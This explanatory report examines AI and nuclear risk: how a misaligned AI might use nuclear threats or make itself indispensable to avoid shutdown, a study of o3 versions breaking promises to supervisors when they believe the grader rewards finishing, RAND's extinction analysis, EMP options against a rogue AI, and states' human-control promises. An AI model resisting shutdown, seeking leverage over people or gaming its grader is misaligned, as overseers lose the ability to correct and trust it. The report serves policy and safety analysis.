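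An AI could try to provoke a war between nuclear states without access to nuclear systems, but it would have very little control over the outcome. Most crises between nuclear states have ended without war. If one did lead to war, the AI could not choose which cities and data centres the missiles would hit. Provoking a war might suit an AI that wanted its enemies distracted, but it is a poor way to pursue most other goals.

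### Would a misaligned AI want nuclear weapons?

An AI that expected people to shut it down would have the same reason as a weak state to want nuclear weapons. Its opponents would hesitate to attack if it could retaliate. Rendall and colleagues describe how people might worry that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI might anticipate a shutdown. Each could then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

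But a nuclear war would endanger the AI as well. It runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to maintain them. When the RAND researchers examined pandemics, they concluded that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Nuclear war would also destroy some of that infrastructure directly.

An AI's dependence on people gives it a reason not to start a nuclear war, but automation would gradually weaken this protection. Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep operating, and it has a 5 percent chance of surviving a nuclear war. Starting one makes sense only if it estimates that it otherwise has a more than 95 percent chance of being shut down. If robots could run power stations and chip factories without people, its chance of surviving a war might rise to 50 percent. Starting one would then make sense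 whenever it estimated that shutdown was more likely than not.

This argument has two other limits. It applies mainly to a large war, since a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might leave most American data centres running. It also assumes that the AI cares about its own future. An AI whose goal was to defeat a particular enemy might accept its own destruction, as some soldiers do. The AI in the earlier example, which learned to prevent attacks by striking first, might not consider its own survival.

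### Would a threat serve it better?

A nuclear threat could protect an AI without destroying what it needs, but only if people believed the threat. Scholars disagree about how well nuclear threats work even for states. *Out of the Loop Again* contrasts Matthew Kroenig, who thinks that deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war can be a rational way to get results, with Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". Compellence means forcing someone to do something. It is usually harder than deterrence, which is all an AI would need if it only demanded to be left running.

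A misaligned AI would still have to prove that it controlled a nuclear weapon. A state can display its missiles because its own soldiers guard them. An AI that had broken into a launch system would be surrounded by people who could disconnect cables, remove warheads or disable the missiles by hand. Once it revealed its access, it might lose that access within hours. It could keep its access for longer if it had loyal people or robots at the site, but then it would already have a good deal of power.

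An AI would probably not survive a nuclear war, which makes such a war unattractive to it and also makes its nuclear threats hard to believe. If everyone knew this, they might call its bluff. Carrying out threats against a power grid, a bank or a politician's reputation would harm the AI less, and it could do so on a small scale first to show that it was serious. Rendall and colleagues mention both intrusion into critical systems and theft of sensitive information as possible sources of bargaining power.

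A misaligned AI might best protect itself from being shut down by becoming useful. Suppose a military relies on one model to track enemy submarines, plan supplies and brief commanders. Engineers find signs that its goals are wrong and ask to switch it off for a month. The generals might agree in peacetime but refuse during a confrontation with another nuclear power, because they would lose much of the information they depend on. The AI would not have to threaten anyone, and safeguards against unauthorised launch would not address the problem.

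### What RAND's extinction study found

Vermeer describes the RAND study's method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and changes to the climate. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. They did not count a catastrophe as extinction if anyone survived.

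One assessment found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. Fires set in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The warheads also could not contaminate all of the planet's usable farmland.

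This conclusion depends on the number of weapons and the physics of explosions, so it holds even for a superintelligence, unless it has more weapons built or combines nuclear war with something else. The researchers note that a disease might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed.

The other two threats worried them more. They could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases, and they thought that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. In every case, an AI would need four things:

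- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. But he recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, which would reduce the damage from a nuclear war whatever started it.

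Extinction is an extremely high threshold. By Vermeer's figures, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. A nuclear war that killed billions would also fall short of extinction, but most governments would still consider it a catastrophe.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, makes a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors rarely kill everyone, so an AI could take control with far fewer deaths and decide what to do with the survivors later. The post cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million inhabitants.

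The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could occupy the country after the surrender. An AI that destroyed one city would need a similar force, such as robots or human followers, to make people obey it for years. Still, the example shows why the RAND result is weak evidence about loss of control, which can happen long before extinction or without it.

The two sides are closer on nuclear weapons than their titles suggest. According to the post, the full RAND report treats both deception of leaders and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks. It rejects them as extinction threats only because it considers a single nuclear winter unlikely to kill everyone.

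### How misaligned are current models?

The best recent experiment on unintended goals concerns a goal much more modest than gaining power. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models learn to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. A model with this goal behaves well as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To find out what a model would do if the grader rewarded something the developers didn't want, the researchers had to change what the model believed about the grader.

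The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy coding work that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

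| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so beliefs about the grader mattered far more late in training. In a separate test, the researchers measured how far gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preferences. The ordinary model shifted by an average of 33 points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

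These results are good evidence that training can produce a goal that nobody intended, but the behavior they document is far less serious than a nuclear threat. The models broke promises about code, the researchers had planted the beliefs, and the public never used these versions of o3. A model that has the goal of scoring well on its current task has no obvious use for nuclear weapons. Højmark and colleagues do suggest that in an extreme case such a model might try to seize control of the process that assigns rewards, but that is a prediction about future systems.

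The closest connection between misalignment and nuclear risk is slanted information. If officers gave higher ratings to reports that sounded urgent, a model that aimed for high ratings might write more urgent reports. It would have no plan to start a war, just as the KGB officers whose reports matched their leaders' fears had none. Armed forces could reduce this problem by having people score a model's reports months later, when they know which were right, but in a nuclear crisis that would be too late.

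*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November article for Axios (Mills, 2026), reports broader fears inside the AI companies. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and that the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

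OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. The company also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

The employees have seen systems that outsiders cannot examine, so their fears deserve weight. But the article gives few details of the tests and does not mention nuclear weapons. Difficulty controlling a model in a company's own tests is evidence about loss of control in general, not evidence that the model could reach a nuclear network or would try to. Most takeover arguments also assume an AI that has surpassed people in virtually every field, and according to the article, the unreleased models have not done so.

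Current models only partly meet RAND's four requirements. They can persuade people and sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended, but there is no sign that any aims at human extinction or nuclear war. Some can break into poorly defended networks, but none can keep power stations and chip factories running without people. An AI could mislead a president without meeting all four requirements, so today's evidence is more relevant to the risk of bad advice than to the risk of takeover.

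### Nuclear force against a rogue AI

A government might also threaten or use nuclear weapons against an AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an AI that has copied itself around the world and poses an imminent threat to humanity or to the US government. One option would be to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground.

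Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering 10 percent of it would therefore take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The United States has far more warheads than that, but it might not have enough of the right design, or enough missiles to deliver them. Operators would also have to space out the explosions so the atmosphere could recover.

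It is very uncertain whether this would work. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and many data centres are built similarly. The pulse might leave the AI's chips working but black out hospitals and telephone networks. The AI would lose much of its electricity, but people would also lose power and the computers they needed to fight back. If the AI had shielded equipment or backup copies, the attack could leave it stronger relative to people than before.

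Vermeer writes that the explosions would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike unless the United States had convinced other governments of its purpose. Other nuclear states might respond before they learned what that purpose was. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting power to particular data centres would probably be better if officials knew where the AI was running.

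His alternatives for an AI that has spread everywhere are not much better. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the AI might still get through on the many remaining routes. A second AI that hunted the first might also escape control. This is a good argument for preventing the situation, but it also means that frightened leaders would have no safe alternative to a nuclear option.

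A government might find it easier to order a nuclear explosion in space than an attack on a city. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* asks whether a government would consider an attack that destroyed electronics without directly killing anyone, and whether others would see it as breaking the taboo on nuclear weapons. Many people could still die afterwards, for example in hospitals without power.

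Leaders would also have to judge how bad the situation was. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible", but officials might not know which they faced. If they thought an AI would be unstoppable within days, they would have a reason to act at once, as would a state that feared a rival's growing lead. Yet the early signs might come from an ordinary software fault, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

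Threatening a misaligned AI with a nuclear attack could make matters worse, because an AI that expected an attack would have more reason to spread, find human allies or act first. It might instead back down if it valued the hardware it would lose, but nobody has experience of deterring an AI, and Vermeer's paper deliberately leaves out whether deterrence would work.

The danger grows if the AI is in another country. Suppose China's government concludes that an American company has lost control of its strongest model. It demands that the United States destroy the data centre running the model and threatens to do so itself. American officials believe the company has the problem under control, and suspect that China is using the incident as an excuse to destroy a rival's AI. Even if the company has lost control, the United States may treat a strike as the start of a war.

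Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on how to report a loss of control, what evidence to share and who may cut the power. Vermeer also recommends planning and coordination before a crisis. Without this preparation, a president who fired a missile to stop an AI would have to explain the launch to Russia and China while their warning systems were tracking the missile.

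## Do promises of human control still protect against more capable AI?

Governments have responded to fears about AI and nuclear weapons mainly by promising that humans will decide whether to use the weapons. This promise rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it offers much less protection against AI that influences the human decision, hacks a rival's command network or helps find the rival's submarines.

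### What have states promised?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. It lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Date | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
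| Britain and France | August 2022 | Nearly the same, in a joint paper with the United States |
| China | November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons", in a joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi |
| Pakistan | 2024 | Informing and executing decisions, in a summit document it endorsed |
| India | February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Russia | 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field |

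In May 2026 the Trump administration renewed its predecessor's promise, saying it would always keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions. It dropped the earlier reference to "all actions critical" to those decisions. This may only be shorter drafting, but the new wording could be read loosely as requiring only one person somewhere in the process. Congress's version, in a defence law for 2025, protects only human actions in carrying out the president's decisions.

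Russia has objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is convenient for Russia, but it has some merit. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds that states have no shared understanding of these terms. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets, regardless of where the operator's information comes from.

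Nuclear states have been less willing to accept a broader promise written by others. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

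States had different reasons for not supporting the resolution, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The United States, Britain and France complained that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China, which abstained, made a similar argument. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan abstained partly because it thought the resolution was too narrow, since AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems.

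### What do the promises leave out?

The narrowest promises cover only the choice to use nuclear weapons, not warning, war planning, intelligence, cyber operations or conventional forces. The American, British and French wording extends to warning and intelligence, since both plainly inform that choice, but the three governments have not agreed with one another on what a human must do at those stages.

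A government can keep its promise of human control and still use AI extensively. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI's assessments or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

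The promises restrict only a state's own launch decisions. A state could use AI to locate every enemy submarine, plan a disarming strike and disable the enemy's communications, and it would still have kept its promise if its president then ordered the attack.

Governments have made no equivalent promise about conventional weapons. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in a weak agreement after opposition from the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments left open whether any later rules would be binding. Yet a conventional war fought partly by AI agents is one of the likelier ways a nuclear crisis could begin.

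### A launch that a human approves

Suppose the United States is at war with North Korea, and North Korean crews are practising with dummy warheads.

1. A model that analyses satellite images reports that crews are fitting nuclear warheads to missiles at three sites. An analyst looks at the images the model has marked and approves the report.
2. A second model combines the report with intercepted messages and estimates an 85 percent chance of a nuclear launch within the hour. An intelligence officer signs the assessment.
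3. A planning model drafts three options: a small nuclear strike on the sites, a larger one, and a conventional strike that would probably miss some of the missiles. It leaves out waiting, because at 85 percent its simulations show more deaths if the president waits. A general approves the list.
4. The president asks whether the intelligence could be wrong. An adviser puts the question to the second model, which answers that two sources agree. Both sources in fact rely on the same images.
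5. The president chooses the small nuclear strike and confirms the order with the codes. Officers check the order and launch the missiles.

People approved every step and the president made a real choice, but AI supplied every fact and option the president was given. The launch still satisfies the Biden–Xi statement and Congress's rule. It arguably satisfies the 2022 American promise too, since a human took part in every critical action.

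Having several people check for mistakes offers less protection if they all rely on the same model. Suppose four people each have a 30 percent chance of noticing a mistake. If they check independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. If all four ask the same model, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance falls towards 30 percent.

More capable AI would be less likely to mistake a dummy warhead for a real one, but people would probably also check its work less. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "insufficient", and warns that machine-written lists of options may leave out creative solutions.

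### Would automation make nuclear threats more believable?

States that promise human control also give up a possible way to make their nuclear threats more believable. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who handed the decision to a machine could not back down as easily, so the enemy might take the threat more seriously.

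The closest precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing launch authority to officers in a bunker after a nuclear attack. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, not to support threats of attack. Some form of it may still be active.

Perimeter kept a human in the loop, an officer who would have had to launch after a machine had determined that the country's leaders were probably dead. A promise that "a human" will decide does not exclude such a system. Russia's 2026 statement is a little stricter, because it mentions oversight by the highest military and political leaders.

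*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether full automation would make a nuclear threat more effective. British participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. In one version, President Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

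| | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

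In the first study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. The first study also included an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study left this out, which made it a harder test. Each member of the public saw one version of the threat, while each MP saw both.

The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret. They thought a launch equally likely whether or not a machine was in charge, but they were less willing to risk one when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates in that case, since nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why Britain had backed down.

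The studies offer some evidence that automated threats would work better, but the effects are moderate and inconsistent. Between 42 and 47 percent of the first group still supported defying Russia. Participants also knew that the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to confirm. Software looks the same from outside whether or not it has a hidden override, so a leader could claim to have handed over control and secretly keep it. Schwartz and Horowitz think even an uncertain claim might frighten an enemy. If so, a state could gain by bluffing, and its rivals might respond by actually automating.

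### Who would be tempted to delegate?

More trustworthy AI lowers the risk of an accidental launch, which makes delegation more attractive. The strength of this effect depends on how secure a state already feels.

Suppose a vulnerable state believes that an automatic system would reduce the yearly chance of a nuclear attack on it by 1 in 1,000, because killing the state's leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. If the system has a 1 in 200 chance each year of launching by mistake, it adds more danger than it removes. If better AI cuts that chance to 1 in 5,000, the government may think the system worthwhile. A state with secure submarines already deters nearly all such attacks. The system might reduce its yearly chance of being attacked by only 1 in 100,000, so even the better version would add more danger than it removes.

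Improved AI should therefore tempt vulnerable states first. Horowitz's earlier candidates were North Korea, which has not endorsed human control, and perhaps Pakistan, which has. Larger powers could also be tempted if a rival's lead in AI made their submarines or command networks less safe. They would have no good way to test a figure such as 1 in 5,000, but a frightened government might take the developers' word for it.

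Leaders who fear a coup or distrust their generals may want to keep personal power, and so be as unwilling to share launch authority with a machine as with their generals. The main worry in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) is a state like Russia, which can already retaliate but might automate to keep others out of a war it had started.

Advanced AI may be poorly suited to threatening an automatic launch. The threat works because a simple computer would launch even if doing so were suicidal. A general-purpose model that understood the consequences might refuse, and an enemy who expected this would have less to fear. A few sensors and a fixed rule would make a more convincing threat, and the Soviet Union had most of the technology for this in the 1980s. Capable AI matters more for defensive systems, where a government wants retaliation to be certain after a real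 attack but impossible after a false alarm.

### What would the proposals change?

Several groups want governments to go further. Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican in July 2026 and issued the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. A treaty with that wording would be difficult to enforce because no government considers its own use of AI reckless. The appeal also makes more specific requests, asking states to lower alert levels, move away from launch on warning and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command. It opposes fully automated self-improvement of AI unless people can monitor and stop it, and supports a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced development.

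The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants its proposed fail-safe reviews to cover AI throughout the nuclear enterprise, including targeting and intelligence. In the North Korean scenario, such a review might have revealed that two apparently separate sources shared the same images. A government can carry one out without a treaty or a rival's cooperation.

Kimball also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. These might stop an agent from jamming a warning satellite, provided its designers knew what the satellite did.

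| Measure | Against faulty AI | Against a capability gap | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision to launch | Stops a machine's error from becoming a launch automatically | No help | Denies AI formal authority, but not influence |
| Fail-safe reviews | Strong help | Some help, by finding weaknesses a rival could exploit | Some help, by finding where AI could mislead officers |
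| Firebreaks | Some help | Little help | Some help, unless the AI can get around them |
| More time to decide | Strong help | Depends on whether forces can survive an attack | Some help, by leaving time to check |
| Limits on self-improving AI | Little help | Strong help if rivals comply | The most direct help |

These measures can conflict. Abandoning launch on warning protects against false alarms, but a state that expects a rival's AI to expose its submarines may want to keep it. That state would probably need mobile launchers, decoys or other survivable forces before it agreed to give up launch on warning. Limits on self-improving AI would address its fear more directly, but it would have to trust that no rival was secretly breaking them.

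Perry World House began a project in November 2026 to find measures that China and different American leaders might accept. It starts from the failure of older methods. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February, and a review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. According to the project, cooperation on AI may be easier than traditional arms control, and commercial testing standards could help because they are already partly public.

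The project also argues that fast progress in AI need not make agreements obsolete, because armed forces adopt technology slowly. This argument is reasonable for equipment inside nuclear command, but less reassuring for hacking or intelligence analysis, where a government could start using a new model within days. The project's focus on how armed forces adopt AI is more useful for addressing faulty or misused systems than a rival's secret lead.

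### Why a simple rule may still be worth having

The strongest argument for the launch rule is that it does not depend on AI being weak. A government can insist that an accountable person make the launch decision even if a machine would make it better.

The rule is also short enough for leaders to agree on. Biden and Xi did not have to define AI, list the parts of a command system or reveal how their own systems worked. Seven nuclear states have accepted some form of the promise, but none voted for the UN resolution that extended it to the whole command system. States can object to a resolution for many reasons, but the difference suggests that fewer would accept a longer list of restrictions.

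A clear rule could also discourage automated threats. A leader who announced that a computer now controlled the missiles would be openly breaking a promise that China, India and others had also made, and could expect less sympathy from them.

None of this makes the rule verifiable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends limits that states impose on themselves, partly because agreements to restrict AI are hard to check. Governments might also use the promise to deflect questions about AI in intelligence or planning. They could reduce that risk by adding a promise that no leader will order a nuclear launch without an assessment that people have prepared from the original evidence without AI. Outsiders could not check that promise either, but a president's staff would know whether they had kept it.
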